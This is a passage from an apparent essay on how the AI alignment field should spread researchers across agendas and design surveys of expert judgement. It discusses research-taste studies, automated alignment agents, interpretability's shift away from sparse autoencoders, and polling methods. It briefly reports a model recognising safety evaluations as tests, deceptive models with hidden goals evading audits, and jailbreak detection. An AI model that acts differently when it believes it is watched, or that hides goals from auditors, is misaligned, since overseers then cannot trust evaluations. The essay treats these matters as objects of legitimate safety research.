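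The best argument for concentration may be that most neglected ideas have little evidence behind them. If B had only a 1% chance of working, independently of A, the ideal number of people on it would be about four, and they would raise the overall chance of success by 0.02 percentage points. Having many such ideas doesn't help much if they all need people. If the field abandoned A and put four people on each of 25 independent ideas with a 1% chance, the chance that any of them succeeded would be about 4%, compared with 50% for A. AE Studio's argument for many shots on goal is therefore much stronger if someone can pick out the ideas with a 10% or 20% chance.

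### Finding out early that an agenda fails

A field can also start with its favourite agenda and switch if it fails. Suppose all 100 researchers begin on A, and halfway through the available time they learn for certain whether A can work. If it can't, they all move to B. If the two agendas succeed or fail independently, the chance of success is about 0.63, slightly better than with the fixed 60/40 split. If the researchers find out only after 90% of the time has passed, the chance is 0.56. An experiment that shows early that a popular agenda can't work may therefore be as valuable as a new agenda.

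This plan assumes everyone can start on B immediately, which is only realistic if someone has kept it going. Kitcher gives the example of continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, calculations seemed to show that no force could move the continents, but a few geologists, including Alexander du Toit, continued to develop the theory. Even if du Toit's choice was unreasonable given the evidence, Kitcher thinks geology was better off with a few such people. A small group can train newcomers and record which approaches have failed, so others lose less time if they have to join later.

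The plan also requires researchers to notice failures in time to switch. Some alignment techniques might work well on every model researchers can study safely and fail only on much more capable ones. RLHF is an example, because people can rate answers they understand, but a future system might give answers that nobody can check. The field may learn too late that such an agenda has failed, so it is more important to work on alternatives from the beginning. Concentrating people on one agenda is much safer if any failure would show up quickly and obviously on current models.

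### Which facts would settle the question?

For the largest agendas, it is most useful to know how much another ten people would add. So many people already analyse features and circuits that moving ten of them elsewhere would probably slow progress only slightly, unless the work depends on very large teams. A funder could check whether groups that recently doubled in size have solved problems they couldn't solve before, or have mainly published more papers of the same kind.

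How much funding the smallest agendas should get depends partly on whether they have enough researchers to produce useful work. The three people on the learning-theoretic agenda might be making steady progress that a fourth would speed up, or they might need fifteen more colleagues before the work is of any use. A small grant would make sense in the first case, but in the second the choice is between a large grant and none.

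The case for an alternative also depends on whether it could succeed where the favourite fails. In the original example, the 60/40 split beats putting everyone on A if B has more than about a 2% chance of working in circumstances where A can't. Researchers could directly measure some of the overlap between methods' failures by training 100 models to have hidden goals and giving them to two teams with different detection methods. If each team missed 20 models and their mistakes were independent, about four models would escape both teams. If they missed the same 20, the second method would have added nothing. The result might not hold for more capable models, but it would still be some evidence of how much the methods' failures overlap.

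## How far can researchers' judgements of promise be trusted?

Any argument for moving people between agendas depends on an estimate of how likely each agenda is to work, and surveys get these estimates by asking researchers. One way to check such judgements is to see whether researchers agree when they rate the same work separately. When ten safety researchers did this in 2026, they agreed about individual proposals hardly more often than chance, except where they were very confident. A better check is to see which work succeeds, but there is much less evidence of that kind, and it is mixed.

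### How often do safety researchers agree?

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) wanted to test whether AI models can judge safety research proposals. They needed human judgements as an answer key, so they first had to find out how much people agree with one another.

Baig and colleagues began with 93 proposals that full-time researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute had written for a four-month fellowship. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, inferred the questions that might have motivated these proposals, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed a test for. It then wrote new proposals to answer those questions. Several rounds of filtering left 45 questions with three proposals each. Each proposal is about 200–250 words long and covers the problem, the research questions, the expected result and the approach.

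Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety judged the proposals, and four of them were assigned to each question. They scored each proposal from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (one that an experienced full-time researcher might have had), and rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs. Each pair discussed its disagreements, and both members could revise their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement only between members of different pairs, so that agreement reached by discussion within a pair didn't count.

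| Judgements included | Agreement with the other pair | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 370 |
| All, after discussion | 49% | 353 |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% | 76 |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% | 65 |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% | 18 |
| Final set of pairs | 77% | 85 |

Random guesses would agree 50% of the time. Overall, discussion didn't make researchers agree more with colleagues outside the conversation. It may have helped those with strong confidence, whose agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but with so few comparisons that rise could easily be chance.

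### Why 77% is too flattering

The final set contains 92 pairs of proposals. Baig and colleagues kept a pair only if one researcher had strong confidence in both scores after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one had appeared in 40. Most pairs combine proposals written for different questions, which often had different judges. To estimate human agreement, they therefore drew a score for each proposal from someone in the other discussion pair and checked whether the same proposal scored higher. It did in 77% of the 85 pairs without a tie.

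These filters make sense for testing AI models, which requires a reliable answer key, but they leave mostly easy cases. Among the comparisons of proposals written for the same question, 285 involved a clear preference on both sides. Of these, 58 were made with strong confidence, and only 18 of those also had the two-point gap. A funder with money for one more grant is usually choosing between proposals that look about equally good, and the filters remove those comparisons.

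The answer key also depends heavily on a few people. One researcher supplied the preferred answer for 38 of the 92 pairs, and three together supplied 79, while four of the ten supplied none. The 77% estimate depends partly on which pairs the limit removed. When Baig and colleagues removed pairs at random, the estimate ranged from 70% to 82%.

The unfiltered 53%, however, may understate how reliable surveys of whole agendas are. One model wrote all the proposals, the filtering had already removed many of the worst, and 72% of the scores were 2 or 3. People often disagree about how to rank things that are nearly equal. Dangerous-capability tests and embedded agency differ far more than two proposals on the same question, so researchers may find them easier to rank. But a proposal specifies what someone would do, whereas two people who rate "interpretability" may have quite different projects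 in mind.

The judges also had only 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. One reader objected that nobody can form a considered opinion in that time, and the recorded discussions partly support the objection. In 17% of disagreements one researcher had misread the proposal, in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work, and in 6% both found the text confusing. More time would probably have resolved many of these disagreements.

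It would have helped less with the other disagreements. Another 23% of disagreements came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from different views on how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty. People can differ on that weighting even when they fully understand a proposal. O'Brien and colleagues avoided some of this problem by asking about importance and tractability separately. But their respondents spent only about one and a half to three minutes on each area, so they were relying on what they already knew.

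MATS tests some of its applicants by asking them to evaluate a hypothetical research direction, and their scores have a similarly weak relationship with mentors' decisions. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* compares the two for 393 applicants for summer 2026. In a random pair of one applicant whom mentors ranked for a place and one whom they didn't, the ranked applicant would have the higher score about 63% of the time. Mentors ranked 47% of the applicants whose answers exceeded expectations and 12% of those whose answers fell below them.

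Mentors also care about things like programming skill, so their choices are unlikely to match the scores closely. They may also have seen the scores, which would make the test look more predictive than it is. The 24 applicants whom MATS flagged for misusing AI tools averaged 64.2 points, almost the same as the top group's 64.4, so a high score doesn't always reflect the applicant's own judgement. A place on the programme is itself only another researcher's opinion of someone's promise.

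### Agreement and accuracy

When two researchers disagree about which of two proposals is better, one of them must be wrong, assuming that one proposal really is better. When they agree, both may be right or both may be wrong. If they agree in a share *a* of cases, their average accuracy must therefore lie in this range:

(1 − *a*) ÷ 2 ≤ average accuracy ≤ (1 + *a*) ÷ 2

Low agreement limits how accurate the researchers can be. At 53% agreement, they can be right at most about 77% of the time on average. At 77% agreement, the upper limit rises to about 89%, but the lower limit falls to about 12%, so high agreement doesn't show that they are accurate.

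If the researchers' mistakes are independent, we can estimate how often they are right from how often they agree. Two people who are each right with probability *p* agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², so 53% agreement would mean that each is right about 62% of the time, and 77% would mean about 87%. But safety researchers read the same papers and learn from the same supervisors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) lists human researchers' shared systematic biases as one reason why errors in different pieces of alignment research are correlated. We couldn't tell from the agreement rate alone whether researchers agreed because of good judgement or a shared bias.

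AI models' results on these pairs are equally hard to interpret. The best model that Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, and the other models' scores were indistinguishable from chance (50%). These scores show that the models don't share these researchers' preferences, but a model that always picked the proposal that would work better would also score badly if the researchers were often wrong.

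Models do much better when they are scored on experimental results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research and development. The models chose experiments and interpreted the outcomes, while a separate AI system wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used experimental computing power about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37.

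Models may do well on one test and badly on the other because deciding what to try next on a given problem is a different skill from deciding which problem deserves four months' work. Another possible explanation is that the experts' preferences between proposals are a poor guide to which would succeed. Someone would have to carry out a randomly selected set of the proposals to find out.

### Researchers' ideas against test results

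One study put experienced researchers' ideas into practice. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (also published as *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*), Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery of users and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor. They used public benchmarks to measure how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score each method closed.

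The 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years, each had up to eight hours to develop a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. Teams of AI agents worked on the same failures for up to 48 hours, testing their methods and learning from the results. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average.

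The human results are useful evidence about judgement, whatever one thinks of the agents. These researchers had published on the failure in question and presumably submitted the idea they thought most likely to work. Yet on three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero while preserving the model's general abilities. Some of these ideas may have been partly successful, because a method scored zero overall unless it improved every one of the three to five benchmarks. Still, people who know a problem well evidently find it hard to tell in advance which method will solve it.

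Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that six human methods for deception closed 20% of the gap on average, compared with 85% for Claude. This doesn't show that the agents had better judgement, because the 20% describes a typical human idea and the 85% describes the best method from a long search. The agents tried about 150 methods for each failure, while the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. Even if human and machine ideas had been equally good, the best of the 156 would have come from the agents 96% of the time. Chen and colleagues decline to treat the results as a direct comparison, and propose that people build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

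They also gave 30 new runs a human idea to start from and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The results were similar, which suggests that the starting point matters little when each test takes half an hour. This doesn't show that human ideas are worthless, because the agents could abandon the human idea after a fair trial and every run drew on the same survey of earlier research. A research agenda may need years before anyone can tell whether it is working, so a bad choice there wastes far more time.

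When free to choose, the agents tended to favour the same approaches, much as people do. On flattery, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach, taken from the leading paper on the subject. Chen and colleagues then ran two searches that accepted only methods an AI judge considered novel. These methods did at least as well on the benchmarks as the usual ones. In a separate audit, where another AI system tried to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation, the novel method did much better on power-seeking and worse on flattery. Two cases are too few to tell whether unusual ideas are generally underrated, but the conventional choice was not always the best one here.

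All of this concerns methods for fixing a known problem with a known measure. Surveys of alignment researchers mostly ask about an earlier choice, which problems deserve attention. The LessWrong author frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, expects agents to take over tasks with an easily checked numerical score, but thinks people will still have to decide which scores are worth improving. That choice is difficult. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three automated alignment projects at the research organisation Arcadia Impact, reports that the metrics often failed to capture the point of the alignment task.

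### What happened to sparse autoencoders?

We can also check researchers' judgements against what later happened to the agendas they favoured. In April 2024, shortly after AE Studio's respondents had put interpretability in their top group, the two main goals of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team both concerned sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a very long list. Researchers hope that each item will correspond to a recognisable concept, such as deception.

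Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task because there is no list of a model's true concepts to compare the results with. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were ever going to help with ambitious goals, they should already make something new possible. The task was to detect when a user wants help with something harmful, including when the request is disguised by a kind of jailbreak that the detector has never seen. They compared sparse autoencoders with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns directly from labelled examples of the model's internal activity.

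The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on new jailbreaks. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit even its training examples. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar kinds of request but distinctly worse than the probe on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority after this experiment, though they would not have done so if other groups had not been finding similar problems. They speculated that the field had over-invested in autoencoders, but kept them as a tool because they had helped expose flaws in the team's own training data. The test assumed that a detector relying on a few concepts should cope better with new cases, which the team later doubted. If that assumption is wrong, even a good autoencoder could have done worse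 in the test.

Others reached a different conclusion about the same field. According to AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind made its announcement in March 2025, and a month later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more work on mechanistic interpretability. He hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years.

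By the end of 2025, the Google DeepMind team had changed its aims more broadly. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that it had given up on the near-complete reverse-engineering of models. The team now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, finds a related task that researchers can measure on current models, and checks whether its methods help. Even curiosity-driven projects have a time limit, ideally two weeks, after which someone looks for such a task. Nanda, who leads the team, thought he had learned little in the first half of 2024, when it was improving the autoencoders' scores on technical measures. He learned more once he asked what they were useful for. They were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but worse than simple methods at detecting a concept that researchers could already name.

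Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* urges more researchers to work this way. One commenter objected that it is almost impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. If so, a quick practical test would reject some of the best basic research, and a funder could learn little about such research from a low rating for promise. But this argument applies equally to every unproven theory, so it doesn't help the funder choose which ones to support.

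### Did the surveys get it right?

AE Studio's respondents rated interpretability and evaluations together, and many may have had kinds of interpretability other than sparse autoencoders in mind. One team's loss of confidence in sparse autoencoders therefore doesn't prove the respondents wrong.

Google DeepMind's decision reflects rather well on the specialists surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues. They had ranked checking and applying interpretability methods far above analysing features and circuits, and the DeepMind team then moved in much the same direction. The survey closed on 4 March 2025, the month of the team's announcement. I would not give this much weight, though, because negative results were already circulating and some respondents may have been among the people who were changing their minds. The team's decision was also only an expert judgement, and not everyone followed it,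 since Arb Research's estimate of the number of people working on sparse coding rose between 2024 and 2025.

Evaluations, the other favourite, also ran into a problem. Nanda reports that Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour and found none, but the model had detected that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers compared its internal activity on prompts about being in a test with its activity on prompts about talking to a real user, and subtracted the difference. The model then seemed to stop treating the evaluations as tests, so they could give useful results again. Evaluations were still valuable, but in this case they depended on a very simple technique for working with a model's internals, and a survey that rates each agenda separately can't capture that dependence.

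AE Studio's respondents ranked making the AI solve the problem third of four approaches in 2024, but it has since made progress. In 2026, the methods that Chen and colleagues' agents found reduced all ten failures, and the improvements carried over to larger models and to a benchmark the agents had never seen. In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Training on this data closed 65% of the safety gap on the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training.

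Respondents who were sceptical in 2024 may have been worried about a different part of the problem, which is that nobody has a reliable benchmark for whether a superhuman system is safe. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that automated research could produce a convincing but badly mistaken case that a dangerous system is safe, even if the AI agents doing the research aren't trying to sabotage it. Progress on measurable failures has been greater than most readers would have expected from a third-place ranking out of four, but it doesn't address that worry.

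Theory is much harder to check in this way. A theory of corrigibility might matter only for systems that nobody has built, so no benchmark could yet show it overtaking interpretability. Two years of results are therefore little help in judging whether researchers were right to rank it last.

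## How could a survey give better guidance?

The next survey of alignment researchers could give better guidance if its designers drew respondents at random from a list of people in the field, asked them to divide an extra budget among research agendas, and surveyed the same people every year. But these changes would take time, and most of the researchers O'Brien and colleagues invited did not respond to their survey.

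### Drawing a sample

If researchers choose *n* people at random from a large group and a share *p* of them agree with a statement, the 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

The margin of error is widest when half of the sample agrees. In that case, it is about 9 percentage points for AE Studio's 125 respondents, 13 for the 59 people in the 2026 summit survey, and 26 for a panel of 14, such as CaML's.

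These figures understate the likely error because none of the three groups was a random sample. Suppose that 200 of a field's 1,000 researchers favour theory and are more eager than the rest to say so. If 25% of them answer an open invitation and only 10% of the others do, the survey gets 50 answers from supporters of theory and 80 from everyone else. Support for theory then appears to be 38%, with a margin of error of about 8 points, when the true figure is 20%. A sample ten times as large with the same response rates would have a smaller margin of error, but the estimate would still be 38%.

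A random sample requires a list to draw from, known as a sampling frame. Survey designers could build one by combining the names on papers in the Shallow review with staff lists from companies, non-profits and university groups, then removing duplicates. Staff lists matter because many company researchers publish little. O'Brien and colleagues did part of this when they wrote to 470 people, mostly researchers who had written key papers, in December 2024. They invited another 45 in February after finding that some categories had few answers. Designers could also use the list to check whether the people who answered differ from those who didn't in experience, employer or subject.

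If they do differ, weighting can correct part of the error. In AE Studio's data, about 55% of published researchers and 75% of unpublished ones supported a pause or dramatic slowdown in AI development. If half of the sample had published, overall support would be 65%. If the sampling frame showed that 80% of the field had published, each published respondent should count as 1.6 people and each unpublished one as 0.4, which lowers support to 59%. These unequal weights would also make 125 answers only about as precise as 92 equally weighted ones, widening the margin of error from 9 points to 10.

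Designers can weight by organisation in the same way. If 30 of 125 respondents came from a training programme that accounts for 5% of the field, each should get about a fifth of the normal weight. But weighting assumes that the people who answered resemble others in their category. If the only senior researchers with time for a survey are those who have become disillusioned with their work, doubling their weight makes the result less representative.

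A low response rate leaves a lot of room for this kind of error. If 10% of a random sample answers and half of them agree with a statement, the share of the whole sample that agrees could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. If 60% answer, the range is 30% to 70%. It would therefore be better to follow up with 100 randomly chosen people until 60 reply than to collect 125 answers from 1,200 invitations, roughly the numbers implied by O'Brien and colleagues' response rate. Paying respondents more might raise the response rate. AE Studio calculated that its $40 donation was worth $120 to $240 per hour, if the form took 10 to 20 minutes.

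### Three ways to ask about one agenda

Here is how a survey might ask about mechanistic interpretability in three different formats.

| Format | Example |
|---|---|
| Agree or disagree | "Mechanistic interpretability is a promising approach to alignment." (Five answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree") |
| Divide a budget | "Funders will spend an extra $20 million on technical alignment research next year, on top of everything they spend now. Divide 100 points among these ten agendas to reduce the risk of catastrophe as much as possible. How many points go to mechanistic interpretability?" |
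| Forecast | "One team will train 20 models to conceal a hidden goal. What is the probability that, by 31 December 2028, auditors who can inspect the models' internals will identify the goal in at least 16 of them, in a public test where auditors without that access identify it in 10 or fewer?" |

The first item takes a few seconds to answer, but it doesn't force anyone to choose. Two researchers could agree that all ten agendas are promising even if one would give interpretability 60 of the 100 points and the other 5. The budget question reveals this difference. It also states that the money is additional, so respondents don't have to guess whether more for one agenda means less for another, as they had to in the summit survey.

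Dividing a budget of points takes several minutes and requires an opinion on every agenda, so some specialists would give up or fill in the unfamiliar ones at random. The survey should let them mark the agendas they don't know. Others might give all their points to their own work. The designers could ask what each respondent works on, then publish a second set of results that excludes points people gave to their own agendas. They should also publish the spread of answers, because an average of 20 points could mean that everyone gave 20 or that one person in five gave 100 and the rest gave none.

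One advantage of forecasts is that they can eventually be checked against what happened. A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave the audit an 80% chance of success would score 0.04 if it succeeded and 0.64 if it failed. After a few dozen forecasts, a funder could start giving more weight to people who had predicted well.

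But someone who forecasts audits well may still judge poorly where money should go. She might correctly expect auditors to find goals that another team has planted, but wrongly assume that they would also find goals that arise by accident. If she gives a low probability, readers can't tell whether she thinks the agenda is hopeless or expects nobody to fund it. Forecasts also take the most time, because designers must specify what counts as success and respondents must read and think through the conditions.

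### What vague wording does to the answers

CaML's polls left those conditions out, so the same opinion could go in the middle of the scale or at one end. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026), an early set posted in June, included the statement that robust alignment requires some intervention during pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. One reader said he neither agreed nor disagreed, because robust alignment should work with or without such an intervention. Tidmarsh replied that this view should count as strong disagreement.

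Another reader expected every current approach to fail and thought the eventual solution would look completely different. Brazilek explained that "disagree" was meant to cover both this view and the view that later training is enough. Someone who thought developers could already align a model after pretraining would therefore have given the same answer as someone who thought nobody had any idea how to do it.

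The July polls had similar problems. One statement was that if animals continue to exist after AGI, "animal suffering will not persist". A respondent took this to mean zero suffering, which he thought would require the end of animal life. CaML had meant that suffering would be overwhelmingly reduced, and said anyone who expected a 99.9% reduction should agree almost completely.

This also affects the finding that 84% of voters thought deceptive AI systems would be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. One voter pointed out that the statement gave no frequency, and that some system would almost certainly succeed at least once. CaML replied that it had been thinking mainly of strategically vital situations, and that complete disagreement would signal confidence that the tools could basically solve the problem. A voter who expected the tools to catch 95% of deceptive systems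 could reasonably have chosen either side, so the 84% may include many people who think highly of interpretability.

Vasco Grilo, a commenter on the EA Forum, said that his answers to CaML's questions could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on the definitions. He advised CaML to make its questions precise enough for Metaculus, a forecasting website whose questions come with rules for deciding the outcome. He accepted that fewer people would then take part, and CaML agreed that it faced a trade-off. CaML had told readers that the July polls would take less than five minutes, which allows about 20 seconds for each of the 15 statements, too little time to read a paragraph of definitions and form an opinion.

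Designers can fix some wording problems without taking more of respondents' time. O'Brien and colleagues went through a draft of their survey with each of a small group of experts, then clarified the rating scales and descriptions. Five such conversations would probably have exposed the problem with "will not persist". A "don't know" button would also help, because CaML concedes that it could not distinguish unsure voters from those with a considered middle view.

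### Using people's guesses about each other

A majority can be wrong when only a minority has crucial information. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) give the example of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large and famous city. Those who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg, and they expect to be outnumbered. The researchers therefore ask everyone for an answer and for a guess at how others will answer. They choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

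The same method could apply to two research agendas. Suppose that 80% of researchers would favour A if A were better, but 60% would still favour A if B were better, because A gets more publicity. Also suppose that everyone knows these percentages and initially thinks A and B are equally likely to be better. A would win a majority vote in either case, so the winner doesn't show which agenda is better.

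A researcher who favours A should think there is a 57% chance that A is better, and so predict that 71% of her colleagues favour A (0.57 × 80 + 0.43 × 60). One who favours B should think there is a 33% chance that A is better, and so predict that 67% of her colleagues favour A.

| | If A is better | If B is better |
|---|---|---|
| Share who favour A | 80% | 60% |
| Average prediction of that share | 70% | 70% |
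| Surprisingly popular agenda | A | B |

Across 490 questions on subjects such as state capitals, skin lesions and art prices, Prelec and colleagues' rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The art results are the most relevant to neglected research. When a work was worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority vote had only a 10% chance. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, and a majority vote counts that shared knowledge once for each voter. Reviewers of unusual research ideas may have the same problem, since they all know that most such ideas fail. For the artworks, the rule lowered the share of votes needed for a high valuation from 50% to about 25%.

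AE Studio's paired questions already collect respondents' own opinions and their guesses about others' opinions. Berg and colleagues report that most respondents did not expect AGI within five years but thought the community did. The surprisingly popular answer is therefore that AGI would not arrive by early 2029. Theory could also be surprisingly popular despite coming last. If 25% of respondents called it "very promising" but they had predicted that only 10% would, this would count in its favour under the rule. Anyone can look for such gaps in the *alignment survey dashboard* repository.

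However, AE Studio had respondents guess the community's overall view on a five-point scale, while the original rule needs percentages. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (Hosseini, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to use rougher guesses. In its experiment, 720 online workers compared countries by population, films by earnings and paintings by price. Using even simple predictions, such as which option most people would choose, gave better results than ordinary voting. But the researchers needed 15 questions with known answers to convert these predictions into percentages, and nobody knows the right answers for alignment agendas. The next survey could avoid this step by asking what percentage of respondents will call each agenda "very promising".

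Prelec had used the same two kinds of answer in 2004 to reward honesty, in a scoring system called the Bayesian truth serum. Part of a respondent's score depends on how surprisingly popular her answer is:

score = log(actual share who gave the answer ÷ average predicted share)

The average here is a geometric mean. If 30% of respondents prefer theory and the average prediction was 15%, each of them scores log 2, or about 0.69. If the other 70% prefer evaluations and the average prediction was 85%, each of those scores about −0.19. A researcher who likes theory should take her own opinion as a sign that it is more common than others realise. She can therefore expect to score best by stating it, as long as she thinks everyone else will be honest. Respondents also gain points for accurate predictions, which discourages her from predicting a falsely low share for theory to make it look surprisingly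 popular.

### When the surprisingly popular answer is wrong

The "surprisingly popular" method works only if some respondents know more than the rest. *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) tested it on sports results and the 2018 US elections.

| Who made the predictions | Events | Majority vote correct | Surprisingly popular answer correct |
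|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 216 football games | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| Students with the best scores on a football quiz | The same games | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| People who called themselves extremely knowledgeable about politics | 110 election races | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| People with the best scores on a politics quiz | The same races | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| Mostly basketball fans from online forums | 465 basketball games | 65.9% | 67.3% |

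The gains are small, but the rule helped all three groups that were demonstrably knowledgeable and did worst with people who only said they were knowledgeable. Alignment surveys have mostly relied on respondents' own descriptions of their expertise. A short test would be a better guide to expertise, but it would take more time and might put off senior researchers.

The rule doesn't help when the evidence misleads everybody, because then there is no informed minority to find. It can also pick out a minority that is stubborn rather than informed. If 5% of respondents support a hopeless idea and everyone expects 2%, the idea is surprisingly popular.

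The rule can also give a misleading result if the sample is unrepresentative. If people who expect AGI soon were too busy to fill in AE Studio's form, the opposite view would look surprisingly popular just because those people were missing.

Long lists of agendas are also hard to rank. Ten agendas can be ranked in more than 3.6 million ways, so Hosseini and colleagues compare the options two at a time. *Surprisingly Popular Voting for Concentric Rank-Order Models* (2024) notes that researchers don't yet fully understand when the method recovers the true ranking, or how many answers it needs. Three raters per area, as in parts of O'Brien and colleagues' survey, would be far too few. Asking for predictions also roughly doubles the number of questions. Hosseini and colleagues' workers spent about 15 minutes on ten questions and two short tutorials.

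### Asking the same people every year

Asking the same panel of researchers the same questions every year can help explain why survey results change. If support for interpretability falls from 60% to 45%, for example, the panel's answers can show whether researchers changed their minds or newcomers with different opinions replaced people who left. They can also reveal changes that the totals hide, such as 20 people giving up on interpretability while another 20 take it up.

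A panel also measures change more precisely. With two separate random samples of 125 people each, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 12 points. If the same 125 people answer twice and about one in ten changes their answer, the margin is between 5 and 6 points.

A panel can also follow people who leave the field, whom a survey of current researchers misses. The organisers could ask them which agenda they abandoned and why. They could record the opinions of newcomers who haven't yet read much of the literature, then see whether those opinions move towards the majority's. To test for herding directly, they could show the previous year's results to a randomly chosen half of the panel. If that half moved closer to the majority than the other half did, some of its members were probably following their colleagues.

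Keeping a panel together is hard. In Rutchick and colleagues' football study, 227 students completed the first survey, but no more than 161 made predictions in any week, even though they earned course credit. If 80% of a panel of 125 came back each year, only 51 would remain after four years. The organisers would need to recruit some newcomers every year, especially as most of AE Studio's respondents had been in the field for less than two years. They would also have to link each person's answers over time, so respondents could no longer be fully anonymous. In such a small field, an employer, a research topic and a starting year may be enough to identify someone, and people may be less frank about an agenda their employer funds.

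The organisers could reduce the work by giving each person only part of the survey. All 125 might divide the budget, for instance, while each answered two of ten forecasts chosen at random. Every forecast would then get about 25 answers. That gives a margin of error of about 20 points, which is small enough to show that most researchers expect an agenda to fail, but too large to rank two agendas that look about equally good.
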